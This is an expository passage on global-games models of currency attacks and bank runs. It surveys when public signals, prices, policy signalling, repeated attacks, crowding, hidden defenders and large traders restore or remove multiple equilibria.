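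Hellwig is right that a small amount of private noise does not by itself guarantee uniqueness. But his objection does not contradict the 1998 theorem, which assumes that there is no informative public signal. In their 2005 note, Morris and Shin say that uniqueness arises if there is not "too much public information". On this reading, the limit describes a situation in which private information dominates, and whether it applies to a particular market depends on how precise both kinds of information are. If official statistics locate θ with a standard deviation of 0.1, private errors of up to 0.025 guarantee uniqueness. If the statistics are ten times as accurate, private errors can be no larger than 0.00025. Speculators who rely mainly on the same statistics are unlikely to have private information that precise.

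These results assume that all players have the same prior. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) finds that when players' priors differ, a sufficiently precise public signal can instead ensure only one threshold equilibrium.

### Public news can matter even when it says almost nothing new about θ

If both errors vanish while α²/β stays below the bound, the equilibrium remains unique but still depends on y. In their 2001 paper on macroeconomic models, Morris and Shin give an example with lenders who must decide in each period whether to go on funding a project. They all know what the fundamentals were last period, and each has a private signal of what they are now. As the periods get shorter, both errors shrink, but α²/β stays at 1. In the notation used here, the threshold approaches the solution of

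θ* = Φ(θ* − y + Φ⁻¹(1 − c)).

With a cost of 0.5, a fall in y from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.566. The total effect combines the 0.1 fall in y with the 0.066 rise in the threshold, so it is about 1.66 times as large as it would be with a fixed threshold. A model with a fixed default point leaves out the rise in the threshold. Morris and Shin suggest that this could explain why a standard model of debt pricing, which does not allow for the lenders' coordination problem, overvalues risky bonds.

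The March 2001 draft of their survey has a similar example for the investment game, in which players invest if their estimate of θ is above a cutoff κ. Morris and Shin let both errors vanish with α²/β approaching a constant, set the constant to 1, and suppose that the public news is bad, with y = 1/3. The limiting cutoff then solves

κ − √2 Φ⁻¹(κ) = 1/3.

The draft gives the answer as 0.7, but the solution is about 0.565. At 0.7 the left side is −0.04, and a cutoff of 0.7 would require a constant of about 4. The corrected number still supports the draft's point that bad public news makes players more cautious, raising their cutoff above the 0.5 they would use without it, even though they barely use that news to estimate θ.

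They are more cautious because y still affects what they believe about one another. For another player's estimate to reach 0.565, his private signal must be slightly higher than that to offset the low public signal. The difference shrinks as the errors do, but it is always about 0.23 standard deviations of the private error. The marginal player therefore expects 56.5% of the others to stay out, however precise the signals are. But as the signals become more precise, the public signal is less likely to be 1/3 when θ is near 0.565. That gap is 2.3 standard deviations of the public error when the private error is 0.01 and the public one is 0.1, and 23 when they are 0.0001 and 0.01.

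### Why the publicity multiplier peaks just before uniqueness is lost

In the investment game, the publicity multiplier, which measures the extra influence of public news, equals

[1 + (β/α)s] / (1 − s), where s = √γ φ(√γ(κ − y)).

The denominator, 1 − s, is the slope that the derivative test checks. Better public news makes investing more attractive to the marginal player because she expects more of the others to invest, so the common cutoff must fall until she is indifferent again. The closer the slope is to zero, the more slowly her payoff changes with the cutoff and the further the cutoff has to fall. With private errors of 0.1 and y at 0.5, the multiplier rises from 40 when α is 30 to about 750 when α is 33, just below the limit of 33.2. Beyond that limit, the slope is negative at the middle equilibrium, and two more equilibria appear.

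With the precisions held fixed, the multiplier is largest when y and the cutoff are both 0.5, so public news has the most extra influence when it matches the marginal player's private signal.

The peak appears when public information becomes more precise while private precision stays fixed. The survey draft also says that the multiplier is very small when private information is very accurate, but its own formula implies the opposite. With α = 10, cutting private errors from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the multiplier from 5.5 to about 30. Public news matters less in absolute terms, since the private signal has to fall by only 0.03 for each unit of better news, compared with 0.55 before. The multiplier still rises because it divides this fall by the fall needed by a player who cares only about θ, and that second fall has shrunk even more.

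Morris and Shin cite Michael Chwe's 1998 study of Super Bowl advertising, where the price per viewer is exceptionally high, as indirect evidence that publicity has a value of its own. Viewers of these advertisements know that many others are watching too. This should be worth most to sellers of products that people prefer to buy if others do, such as the Apple Macintosh or beer, and least to sellers of products like batteries. Chwe found that sellers of the first kind of product do pay a premium for large audiences. This supports the idea that people value knowing what others have seen, but it doesn't measure the multiplier.

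A closer test would use data on bank runs. In their 2001 paper, Morris and Shin predict that, for the same actual returns, more depositors will withdraw when the public information is worse. They propose reanalyzing Gary Gorton's data on American banking panics between 1863 and 1914, separating the economic indicators that depositors could easily see at the time from those they could not. If the theory is right, the visible indicators should have had the larger effect.

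## Can prices, policy or past events bring multiple equilibria back?

The bound α/√β ≤ √(2π) takes the precision of public information, α, as given. But in a crisis, players also watch asset prices, the central bank's defence and the outcome of earlier attacks, all of which depend on what the players and the government know and do. This public information can become more precise when private signals do, and it can also change beliefs in ways the bound does not cover.

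### Atkeson's objection

Andrew Atkeson raised the problem in a comment printed with Morris and Shin's 2001 paper. He illustrated their argument with a crowd facing riot police. Rioters get loot if enough people join in, and the police arrest them if too few do. Each person has a private impression of how strong the police are, and nothing on the street combines these impressions into a number everyone can see.

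Morris and Shin had criticised older models for letting players coordinate their actions and beliefs perfectly. Atkeson replied that the role of prices is to coordinate actions, since they adjust until supply equals demand, and that asset prices also bring beliefs together by combining what different traders know. The uniqueness argument requires players to disagree about how likely the possible outcomes are, but in most models with asset markets they agree because they all see the same prices. Atkeson considered this the main obstacle to using global games in macroeconomics.

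A price that revealed θ exactly would restore common knowledge and, with it, both equilibria. But prices also move for reasons unrelated to fundamentals, so it was unclear how much of the objection would still hold in a model where the price reveals θ only roughly.

### A price that combines private signals

In Angeletos and Werning's model, the players trade an asset that pays a dividend of θ before they decide whether to attack. Apart from the price, each player's only information is a private signal with precision β. The supply of the asset is random and nobody observes it, so a low price may mean that the regime is weak or only that supply is large. Let ρ be the players' risk aversion and s the standard deviation of supply.

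Suppose that the price p works like a public signal with precision α, which a trader combines with her own signal x in the usual way. In this model, her demand is her expected gain per unit, divided by ρ times the variance of her estimate:

[(αp + βx)/(α + β) − p] × (α + β)/ρ = β(x − p)/ρ.

The precision of the price cancels out. A trader bets only on the difference between her signal and the price, and she bets more when her signal is more precise. Across the population the private errors average out, so total demand is β(θ − p)/ρ. Setting this equal to a supply of s·u, where u is a standard normal shock, gives

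p = θ − (ρs/β)u.

The price is therefore a public signal of θ with precision

α = β²/(ρs)².

When private precision doubles, traders respond twice as strongly to any gap between θ and the price. A given supply shock then moves the price half as far, and public precision quadruples.

The test compares α with √β, and α now grows with β². Substituting gives α/√β = β^(3/2)/(ρs)². If we write s_x for the standard deviation of the private errors, the bound fails, and several equilibria exist, when

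s² s_x³ < 1/(ρ²√(2π)).

The next table compares this price with a public signal whose precision stays at 6.25. In the table, ρs is 10 and the bound is about 2.51.

| Standard deviation of private errors | α/√β with a fixed public signal | Precision of the price | α/√β with the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 1,600 | 80 |

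Halving the private errors halves the ratio when the public signal is fixed, but multiplies it by eight when the public signal is a price. With a cost of 0.5 and private errors of 0.1, there are three thresholds whenever the price is between 0.21 and 0.79. With errors of 0.05, the range widens to between 0.04 and 0.96. As either the private errors or the supply shocks vanish, every regime with θ between 0 and 1 falls in one equilibrium and survives in another, as under common knowledge. But the multiplicity does not come from common knowledge, because the price never reveals θ exactly while both the errors and the shocks are positive.

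More precise private signals can also make outcomes more erratic while the equilibrium is still unique. With a cost of 0.5, the regime falls if θ is at or below Φ(√(α/β)u). In the example, a supply shock of one standard deviation raises this threshold from 0.5 to 0.60 when private errors are 0.4, and to 0.69 when they are 0.2. A comparable error in the fixed public signal would raise it to 0.84 when private errors are 0.4 and to 0.69 when they are 0.2, so better private information would make the outcome depend less on noise.

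### How far the result depends on the market

The square in α = β²/(ρs)² arises because traders bet ever more heavily as their signals improve. Angeletos and Werning also consider a case where the dividend is θ plus a random amount that nobody can predict. Even a trader who knows θ then faces some risk, so she limits her position, and the price can never become fully precise. If the standard deviation of this extra risk is 0.05 in the example above, there is one equilibrium when private errors are 0.2, several when they are 0.1, and only one again when they are 0.0015 or less.

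The limit is different if the dividend depends on the attack, as the return on a currency contract does. Angeletos and Werning assume a dividend of −Φ⁻¹(A), which falls as the attack grows. The information in the price then has precision β/(ρs)², and several equilibria exist if s² s_x < 1/(ρ²√(2π)). Public precision grows only in proportion to β, which is still faster than √β. Adding unpredictable risk to this dividend does not restore uniqueness as the private errors vanish, because the dividend becomes more sensitive to θ as private signals improve.

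In this version, there can be more than one equilibrium price. A higher price makes players less willing to attack, a smaller attack raises the dividend, and a higher dividend makes the asset more attractive. Demand can therefore rise with the price over some range and meet supply at three prices. Once players see the price, each has only one best action for any given signal.

Multiple equilibria can also return without a financial market if players see what others are doing. For example, depositors may see queues outside a bank, and rioters can see other rioters. If everyone observes Φ⁻¹(A) with a normal error of standard deviation s, several equilibria exist when s² s_x < 1/√(2π). Taken literally, this model lets players react to an attack that is still under way, which standard game theory does not allow. Angeletos and Werning reply that the results are similar if a few players move first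 and the rest see a noisy report of those moves.

The simplest example is a talk show on which N randomly chosen players tell everyone their signals. The average of these signals has precision Nβ, so the bound fails if the standard deviation of private errors is below about 0.4N. With one guest, a standard deviation below about 0.4 is enough. Vulnerable regimes all have strengths between 0 and 1, so private signals with larger errors than this would be rather uninformative.

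*Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises* (Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski, 2005) reaches a related conclusion using the domestic interest rate, a price that is itself part of the currency crisis. Traders with different private information buy and sell domestic bonds, and the interest rate adjusts until the market clears. The rate affects both how many bonds traders want to hold and whether the government devalues. If traders fear a devaluation, they demand a higher rate, which can make the peg too costly to defend.

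Hellwig and colleagues find several equilibria whether high interest rates or a loss of foreign reserves triggers the devaluation. In both cases, the supply of domestic assets must respond strongly enough to the interest rate, and shocks to the supply of bonds must be small enough. In the 2006 published version, they conclude that the uniqueness results do not apply to market-based models of currency crises, except in special cases. Nikola Tarashev studied a similar application and looked for conditions that leave one equilibrium, so an interest rate does not guarantee several equilibria.

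### Morris and Shin's reply

In their 2005 note on public signals, Morris and Shin accept that a price can reverse the effect of private precision, but they doubt that prices reveal as much as these models imply. In the standard model, anyone who learns the average private signal also learns θ, because the individual errors cancel out. Actual prices do not seem to reveal everything relevant, and traders see them at different times.

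Morris and Shin therefore give each player two private signals. Each signal contains an individual error and an error that everyone shares. If an opinion poll announces the players' average estimate of θ, an average of 0.5 could mean that both signals point to 0.5, or that one points higher and the other lower. Players with different signals will interpret the average differently, so the poll does not create common knowledge, even if the signals are very accurate.

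The poll also weights the two signals wrongly. Each person gives less weight to a signal with large individual errors, but pooling everyone's information would remove these errors. The weights in the best pooled estimate should therefore depend only on the shared errors.

As the supply shocks vanish, the weights in the price become correct. If the price left out any useful private information, somebody would trade on it, but in the limit nobody trades. Angeletos and Werning's result therefore still holds in the richer model. Morris and Shin suspect that the result depends on special features of that market, such as the absence of any other reason to trade, and they regret that there is no general theory of what prices reveal when beliefs are this complicated. They also find it hard to relate the abstract uniqueness conditions to real markets. Angeletos and Werning point out that newspapers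 and investors closely followed the forward rate of the peso and the fall in bank deposits before Argentina's crisis of 2001–2002. This shows that people watch such indicators, but it doesn't show how precise the indicators are compared with private information.

### What a visible defence reveals

A central bank can raise c, the cost of attacking, by raising interest rates, and a government can do so by sending more police. If players learned nothing from the policy, it would only change c. But a policymaker who knows θ chooses the policy based on θ, so players can infer something about θ from it. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan showed in 2006 that this inference can create several equilibria in a game that would otherwise have one.

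Lukyanov works out a simple case with a flat prior and uniform errors of at most ε. The policymaker sees θ and can raise the cost of attacking from c to a higher level c′, at a price of (c′ − c)²/2. Keeping the regime is worth θ minus the size of the attack, and abandoning it is worth zero. In the equilibria that Lukyanov studies, the policymaker raises the cost only if θ lies between two limits:

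L = (c′ − c)²/2 and H = 2ε + [1 − 2ε/(1 − c)]L.

When θ is below L, the regime is not worth defending. When θ is above H, the attack is so small that the policymaker prefers to tolerate it. Between L and H, the policymaker raises the cost of attacking, and nobody attacks. The increase is costly to the policymaker too, so only one who means to keep the regime would make it. Players who see it therefore conclude that θ is above L and that the regime will not fall without an attack. If each expects the others to stay out, staying out is best.

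Suppose the cost is 0.4 and errors are at most 0.1. If players learned nothing from the policy and the cost stayed at 0.4, regimes up to 0.6 would fall. If they expect a defending policymaker to raise the cost to 0.6, L is 0.02 and H is about 0.21, so only regimes below 0.02 fall. Most of this protection comes from what players learn from the increase, because regimes up to 0.4 would still fall if the cost were 0.6 for every regime.

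If players instead expect an increase to 0.8, regimes below 0.08 fall, and those between 0.08 and about 0.25 raise the cost. There is a range of such equilibria, which differ in how large an increase players expect from a policymaker who will defend the regime. As the expected increase grows, the collapse threshold L rises towards 0.6, its level without signalling. More precise private signals do not remove this multiplicity, because it does not come from a failure of the bound on α and β.

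Lukyanov asks which of these equilibria a policymaker would prefer. A policymaker who intervenes is always worse off with a higher c′, because it costs more and there is no attack whether c′ is higher or lower. A somewhat stronger policymaker does not intervene and faces a partial attack. The effect of a higher c′ on this policymaker depends on the size of the private errors, ε. If ε is above (1 − c)/(2c), a higher c′ makes the attack smaller. Otherwise, it makes the attack larger or leaves it unchanged.

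With an initial cost of 0.8, the effect of raising L changes direction when the largest possible private error is 0.125. An increase of 0.01 in L shrinks the attack on such a regime by 2% of the population if errors can be as large as 0.25, but enlarges it by 1% if they are at most 0.1. When defence costs more, more weak regimes go without it, which makes inaction a stronger sign of weakness. If private errors are large, more of the fairly strong regimes also go without it, and players then see inaction as less of a sign of weakness.

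Lukyanov also suggests that a large intervention may look like a sign of fear and provoke an attack, as a heavy police presence sometimes does. This may be true of some governments, but it doesn't explain his result, because nobody in his equilibria attacks after an intervention.

Policy has these effects only if players draw conclusions from it. In *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025) study propaganda that shifts citizens' private signals. They assume that citizens take these signals at face value and so infer nothing further about θ from the regime's choice of propaganda. In their model, a regime on the brink of collapse uses no propaganda, but its opponents spend on counter-propaganda.

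### What players learn when a regime survives

Speculators who fail to break a peg can try again. In the dynamic model of Angeletos and colleagues, θ stays the same and players can attack in every period until the regime falls. They receive a new private signal each period, so their private information becomes more precise over time. They know whether the regime is still standing, but not how many players attacked it. Private information is always precise enough to satisfy the static bound, so a one-period game would have a unique equilibrium.

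The first period is like the static game, and the regime falls if θ is at or below a threshold θ*₁. If the regime survives, it becomes common knowledge that θ is above θ*₁. Since θ*₁ is above 0, the lower dominance region has disappeared. No player has a reason to attack alone, whatever her signal, so every later period has an equilibrium in which nobody attacks.

Whether a second attack is also possible depends on the marginal player. If the others' cutoff implies a new threshold θ*₂ above θ*₁, her expected payoff from attacking is

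1 − Φ(√(α + β)(m − θ*₂)) / Φ(√(α + β)(m − θ*₁)) − c,

where m is her estimate of θ before she takes the regime's survival into account, and β is the precision her private information has reached. The fraction adjusts her beliefs for the fact that θ cannot be at or below θ*₁.

Suppose the cost is 0.5 and players initially expect a strong regime, with y = 1 and α = 1. If private precision is 1 in the first period, θ*₁ is about 0.22. The next table gives the probability that the marginal player assigns to collapse in the second period if private precision has risen to 100 by then.

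| New regime threshold θ*₂ | If there had been no earlier attack | If the regime has survived the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 78% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 31% |
| 0.30 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.37 | 61% | 56% |
| 0.48 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 39% | 39% |

Without an earlier attack, the probability falls steadily and equals the cost only once, as the derivative test requires. After a failed attack, it starts at zero, rises and then falls, so it equals the cost twice, at thresholds of about 0.30 and 0.48. The second period therefore has three equilibria, one with each threshold and one in which nobody attacks. The equilibrium at 0.30 is unstable, like the middle equilibrium of the static game.

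The second attack can happen only if players receive new private information. If private precision had reached only 25, the marginal player would put the probability of collapse at no more than about 44% at any cutoff, so nobody would attack. As signals improve, players rely less on the initial belief that the regime is strong. The news that it survived also matters less to a player whose own signal already puts θ well above 0.22.

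The initial belief matters too. In this example, a second attack can become possible only if y is above 0.5, in which case there are infinitely many equilibria and any number of attacks is possible. If y is lower, the first attack is so aggressive that any regime that survives it must be stronger than 0.5. As private information becomes very precise, the highest threshold an attack can have approaches 1 − c, which is also 0.5, so no further attack can succeed and none takes place.

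### What remains predictable

Even with infinitely many equilibria, some outcomes are certain. In the example, regimes up to 0.22 fall in the first period. Those above 0.5 survive in every equilibrium with threshold strategies, although under common knowledge any regime up to 1 could fall. Angeletos and colleagues conclude that fundamentals may predict whether a regime eventually falls, but not when attacks occur or how many there are. However, fundamentals don't determine whether regimes between 0.22 and 0.5 fall, because these survive if players never attack again but may fall if they do.

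The order of events is also partly predictable. After the largest attack possible in a given period fails, players become so much more confident in the regime that no attack can follow until they receive enough new private information. Angeletos and colleagues call this a phase of tranquility, and it lasts longer when information arrives slowly. A phase of distress follows, in which an attack is possible but may not happen. The change can be sudden, because a small improvement in private information can make a large attack possible.

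A central bank can delay another attack by making attacks more expensive. In the example with a private precision of 100, raising the cost from 0.5 to just above 0.56 would rule out a second attack if players learned nothing from the increase. If private precision later reached 10,000, the cost would have to be about 0.75 to do the same. This defence may become too expensive for the bank and so only postpone the crisis.

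If a new public signal arrives in each period, there are several equilibria whatever the initial beliefs, because sufficiently bad news makes another attack possible. If players also learn roughly how large the last attack was, an attack that nearly succeeded can lead immediately to another.

If unobserved shocks also change the regime's strength, a weak regime may have survived by luck. Survival then no longer proves that θ is above a fixed level, and players with very low signals may again want to attack whatever the others do. For shocks of any given size, sufficiently precise private signals leave only one equilibrium in the second period. But if the shocks are small, there can still be several equilibria at intermediate levels of precision, much as in the market with an unpredictable dividend.

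Morris and Shin studied repeated attacks in 1999 and found a unique equilibrium in every period. In their model, the regime's strength changes at random and everyone learns its current value at the end of each period, so players learn nothing extra from the failure of an attack.

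## Which assumptions about payoffs and players does uniqueness need?

Several equilibria can also return even when the players' information easily satisfies the bound on α and β. The proofs of uniqueness assume that attacking is best at very low signals and refraining is best at very high ones, and that a larger attack never makes attacking less attractive. They also assume that the players are small and alike and have only two actions. The effect of dropping an assumption depends greatly on which one is dropped.

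### Dominance regions at both ends

Uniqueness fails if an attack by the whole population could bring down any regime, however strong. In the earlier example with a cost of 0.4 and errors of at most 0.05, the critical mass then equals θ up to 1 and stays at 1 for all stronger regimes. The cutoff of 0.61 is still an equilibrium, but so is attacking at every signal. If everyone does that, every regime falls and each attacker earns 0.6, so nobody gains by holding back.

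Iterated deletion now works from one side only. It still rules out refraining at all signals below 0.61, but it can't start from the high signals, because none is high enough to make refraining the best reply when everybody else attacks. In the opposite case, where no regime falls without an attack, never attacking is an equilibrium. This is why the dynamic model of Angeletos and colleagues always has an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again after a failed attack.

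The dominance regions can be very small, but a model needs a reason for them to exist. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) face this problem in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*. If everyone else withdraws, the bank runs out of money, so a depositor should withdraw too, however good the bank's investments are. To create an upper dominance region, they assume that in the very best states the investments pay their full return early, so the bank can pay everyone. Alternatively, a rich outsider who was sure of the investments' value might buy the bank and pay its debts. Goldstein and Pauzner concede that this is less plausible if the bank represents the whole world economy, because no outside lender is left.

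Without the upper region, running at every signal becomes an equilibrium of the model. There may also be equilibria in which depositors always run below the original threshold and sometimes run above it. Any of three extra assumptions would select the original threshold: that depositors coordinate on the equilibrium that is best for all of them, that they never run at the very highest signals, or that their actions depend on their signals and switch only once. Deletion made these assumptions about behaviour unnecessary.

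### When a larger run weakens the incentive to run

The same bank model also lacks full strategic complementarity. It builds on a 1983 model by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, in which each depositor puts in 1 and the bank promises a fixed payment slightly above 1 to anyone who withdraws early. Some depositors need their money early and always withdraw. The others can wait and share what the bank has left, which pays a high return with a probability that rises with θ.

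If the promised payment is 1.25, the bank runs out of money when 80% of depositors withdraw. Up to that point, each withdrawal leaves less for those who wait, so the incentive to withdraw grows. Beyond it, waiting is worth nothing however many people withdraw, and those who withdraw compete for a fixed sum. Each of them gets 1.25 if 80% withdraw, but has only an 80% chance of being paid if everyone does. The incentive to withdraw is therefore a fifth lower when everyone withdraws than when 80% do.

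This defeats the usual argument, in which the largest and smallest strategies set limits for all the others. Goldstein and Pauzner replace complementarity with two weaker properties:

- Single crossing: as withdrawals increase, a depositor's preference switches from waiting to withdrawing only once.
- One-sided complementarity: as long as waiting is the better choice, each further withdrawal makes it less attractive.

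With uniform errors and all states equally likely in advance, the derivative test still works. The marginal depositor has the same beliefs about the number of withdrawals whatever cutoff all depositors share. A higher cutoff affects her only by raising the θ she expects, which makes waiting more attractive, so she can be indifferent at one cutoff at most.

Depositors on either side of this cutoff must also want to follow it. This is easy to show with uniform errors, because each depositor considers a range of states that are all equally likely. If her signal is slightly below the cutoff, her range is slightly lower than the marginal depositor's. It excludes some of the strongest states, where few people withdraw and waiting is better than withdrawing, and includes some weaker ones, where everybody runs. The weights on the states in between stay the same. By single crossing, the change can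 only make waiting less attractive, so she withdraws.

To rule out equilibria without a single cutoff, Goldstein and Pauzner suppose that such an equilibrium exists. Let B be the highest signal at which depositors are willing to run, and A the next lower signal at which they are again willing to wait. Depositors at either signal must be indifferent between running and waiting. The ranges of states they consider possible may overlap, so the proof compares the parts outside the overlap, which are the top of B's range and the bottom of A's.

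As θ rises through the top of B's range, withdrawals fall as fast as uniform errors allow, because each step replaces depositors who run with depositors who wait. The proof pairs each of these states with one at the bottom of A's range, where the state is weaker and at least as many people run. Both differences make waiting worse at A than at B, so the two depositors cannot both be indifferent. This step uses one-sided complementarity, which ensures that extra withdrawals hurt those who wait wherever waiting would have been better than running.

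The survey by Morris and Shin extends the first half of this result to other errors. Their lemma assumes single crossing, a flat prior and the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that a higher signal always makes higher states relatively more likely. Normal errors have this property. The lemma proves that there is only one threshold equilibrium, but it does not rule out other kinds of equilibria. The comparison of A with B relies on uniform errors, and Morris and Shin write that they do not know whether the conclusion of that comparison holds for any other errors.

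Without some restriction on the errors, there may be no threshold equilibrium. Suppose that half of the depositors have errors very close to −0.01 and the other half have errors very close to +0.01, and that one depositor's signal exceeds the cutoff by slightly more than the spread of errors within each group. If her error is one of the low ones, nobody has a signal below the cutoff. If it is one of the high ones, the half of depositors with low errors have signals below the cutoff. She therefore expects either no withdrawals or withdrawals by half the depositors, with equal probability.

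Suppose the gain from withdrawing is −0.9 when nobody else withdraws, 1 when half do, and 0.5 when everyone does. The average over all possible shares can still be zero, so the marginal depositor can be indifferent. But the depositor just above her expects a gain of 0.05 from withdrawing, although the cutoff rule requires her to wait. This could not happen with full complementarity. Morris and Shin note that some distribution makes the cutoff rule fail in this way whenever complementarity fails at the threshold state. If complementarity fails only at other states, uniqueness can still hold for every distribution, given a condition on average payoffs.

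Because the threshold is unique, Goldstein and Pauzner can calculate how likely a run is, which Diamond and Dybvig could not do with two equilibria. If the bank promises only 1, depositors run only when the investments are so poor that liquidating them early is efficient. A higher promise insures depositors who turn out to need their money early but also causes runs on sounder banks. The best promise is still above 1 if early liquidation is rarely efficient, but it is lower than it would be if runs never happened.

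They expect the same pattern in other markets. A young company may need a minimum number of investors to survive. Once it has them, each further investor raises the share price and makes buying less profitable. Jean-Charles Rochet and Xavier Vives avoided the difficulty in another bank-run model by having fund managers decide whether to withdraw and giving them payoffs with full complementarity.

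### When attackers get in each other's way

Crowding can also remove a dominance region. *Competing to Coordinate* (Bunsupha and Ahuja, 2018) studies speculators who sell a currency and must buy it back after the peg breaks. When more of them attack, they pay a higher price to buy it back, so each one profits less.

Suppose a successful attack gives each attacker 1 − 0.8A, where A is the share of players who attack, and attacking costs 0.4. An attacker then breaks even when 75% attack and loses 0.2 when everyone does. The lower dominance region disappears because even a player who is certain that the regime will fall no longer prefers to attack regardless of what the others do.

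A threshold strategy cannot be an equilibrium here. If everyone attacks at all signals below some cutoff, a player with a very low signal expects everyone to attack and prefers to stay out. If everyone refrains at low signals, she would earn 0.6 by attacking alone. The same reasoning rules out every strategy that switches between the two actions a finite number of times, because such a strategy prescribes a single action at all sufficiently low signals.

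With uniform errors, Bunsupha and Ahuja construct an equilibrium in which players switch between attacking and refraining infinitely many times as the signal changes. They show that it is the only equilibrium in which the size of the attack moves in one direction as the fundamental changes. As the errors vanish, it approaches a simpler rule in which players refrain above a threshold and attack with a fixed probability below it. If crowding is weak enough that an attack remains profitable when everyone joins, there is again a unique threshold equilibrium.

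Uniqueness does not require complementarity either. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* covers a class of two-action games in which each player who acts makes acting less attractive to the others. One equilibrium remains as the errors in the signals vanish, if the players' payoffs differ in a way that everyone knows. The players then use different cutoffs, and the differences in payoffs determine the order of the cutoffs.

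### A hidden defender

In Lukyanov and Yosifov's model, the small traders have the usual payoffs, but a large investor can secretly defend the peg, which offsets the attacks of a share λ of the traders. If he defends, the regime falls only when A − λ is at least θ. The traders don't see his choice before they act, so it gives them no information, unlike visible policies that signal a government's strength.

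For any common cutoff, the regime now has two thresholds, θ* if the investor does not defend it and a lower one if he does. His defence is decisive only in the states between them. He earns 1 if the regime survives and pays a cost if he defends it, so he defends only when the probability that he will be decisive exceeds this cost. This can happen only at intermediate signals.

In the paper's main example, the public information has mean y = 0 and precision α = 0.001, the traders' signals have precision β = 8, and attacking costs c = 0.919. The investor can offset 80% of the traders, his signal has precision 20, and defending costs him 0.71. The ratio α/√β is about 0.00035, roughly 1/7,000 of the bound of 2.51. Without the investor, there would be a single threshold at about 0.081, which is 1 − c.

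With the investor, the marginal trader must subtract the chance that a defence will defeat an otherwise successful attack.

| θ* that the common cutoff produces | Marginal trader's payoff if nobody defended | Reduction due to the defence | Her actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0037 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 0.0200 | 0.061 | 0.082 | −0.021 |
| 0.0438 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0 |
| 0.0490 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
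| 0.0810 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second column falls steadily, as the derivative test requires. The last column is positive at very low thresholds, then falls below zero, rises above it and falls below it again, so it crosses zero three times.

In the middle of the range, a higher cutoff makes attacking more attractive to the marginal trader, even though she expects a stronger regime, because it deters the investor from defending. When traders are cautious, the attack grows little as the regime gets weaker, so a defence can save even very weak regimes. At the lowest equilibrium, it moves the threshold from 0.004 down to −0.620, and the investor can be up to 84% sure of being decisive, which is above his cost of 0.71. When traders use a higher cutoff, many more of them attack weak regimes. At the highest equilibrium, a defence would lower the threshold only from 0.081 to −0.360, and the investor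 could be at most 68% sure of being decisive, so he never defends.

| Regime threshold θ* | Traders' cutoff signal x* | Signals at which the investor defends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0037 | −0.943 | −0.487 to −0.129 |
| 0.0438 | −0.560 | −0.236 to −0.157 |
| 0.0810 | −0.413 | None |

This happens only if the investor's cost is intermediate. His signal is too imprecise to make him more than about 92.6% sure of being decisive, so at a higher cost he never defends and the usual threshold is the only one. At a cost below about 67.6%, he would also defend at the usual threshold, and the construction would no longer work. Even a cost between these limits does not guarantee this pattern of three equilibria.

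Lukyanov and Yosifov prove the count with interval arithmetic. The computer stores each number as a range that is certain to contain it, rounding the ends of the range outwards, instead of rounding the number itself to the nearest decimal. If the whole range for a payoff is above zero, the payoff is positive. In their calculation, the marginal trader's payoff changes sign between thresholds of 0.0035 and 0.0040, between 0.0435 and 0.0440, and between 0.0805 and 0.0815. Since the payoff is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in each interval.

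A second calculation excludes any other solution by dividing the possible thresholds from 0 to 1 into seven pieces.

| Thresholds | What the calculation proves about the marginal trader's payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0001 | Positive |
| 0.0001 to 0.018 | Falls throughout, so it is zero at most once |
| 0.018 to 0.024 | Negative |
| 0.024 to 0.048 | Rises throughout, so it is zero at most once |
| 0.048 to 0.050 | Positive |
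| 0.050 to 0.090 | Falls throughout, so it is zero at most once |
| 0.090 to 1 | Negative |

The program also checked that traders on either side of each cutoff want to follow it. So there are exactly three equilibria in which all the small traders use the same cutoff. The proof does not cover equilibria in which traders use different cutoffs, or strategies not defined by a single cutoff.

The example still has exactly three such equilibria after any sufficiently small change in the two costs, the investor's capacity, or the precision of the private signals. With everything else fixed, at least three exist whenever the investor's cost is between 0.70 and 0.72 and the traders' cost is between 0.909 and 0.929. But Lukyanov and Yosifov chose the numbers to produce the effect, not to match a real currency. A trader must be about 92% sure of success before attacking, and a single investor can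 offset four fifths of the market.

### A large attacker

A large player on the other side of the market does not have this effect. In *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) give one trader a share λ of all speculative funds and divide the rest among a continuum of small traders. The large trader also receives a private signal and moves at the same time as the small traders. All states are equally likely before the signals arrive.

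As in the model with a defender, there are two critical states. Below the lower one, the small traders can break the peg alone. Between the two, the peg breaks only if the large trader joins in. If the small traders raise their common cutoff, both critical states rise, but by less than the cutoff does. The large trader's cutoff rises by the same amount as the upper critical state. The marginal small trader's payoff therefore falls as the common cutoff rises, and is zero at only one value of that cutoff.

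Deletion also leaves only this equilibrium, because a bolder attack by either side makes attacking more attractive to the other. The large trader attacks at every signal below his cutoff, so he always becomes more likely to attack as the regime gets weaker. The defender, by contrast, acts only in a middle range, which bolder traders can shrink or move.

The large trader does affect where the threshold lies. In the limit as all the errors vanish, the threshold depends on how the two kinds of error compare. Corsetti and colleagues derive formulas for the two extremes, which give the following thresholds at a cost of 0.4.

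| Large trader's share of funds, λ | Threshold if he is far better informed than the small traders | Threshold if he is far worse informed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

A well-informed large trader attacks almost exactly when an attack with his help would succeed, so the small traders can rely on him. If his information is poor compared with theirs, a small trader at the cutoff assigns his attack a probability of only 1 − c, here 60%. When λ is 0.5, for example, she must believe the peg has a two-thirds chance of falling with his help, since 60% of two thirds is 40%, her cost. A badly informed trader with half the funds therefore moves the threshold much less than a well-informed one would, and a badly informed trader with up to 40% of the funds does not move it at all.

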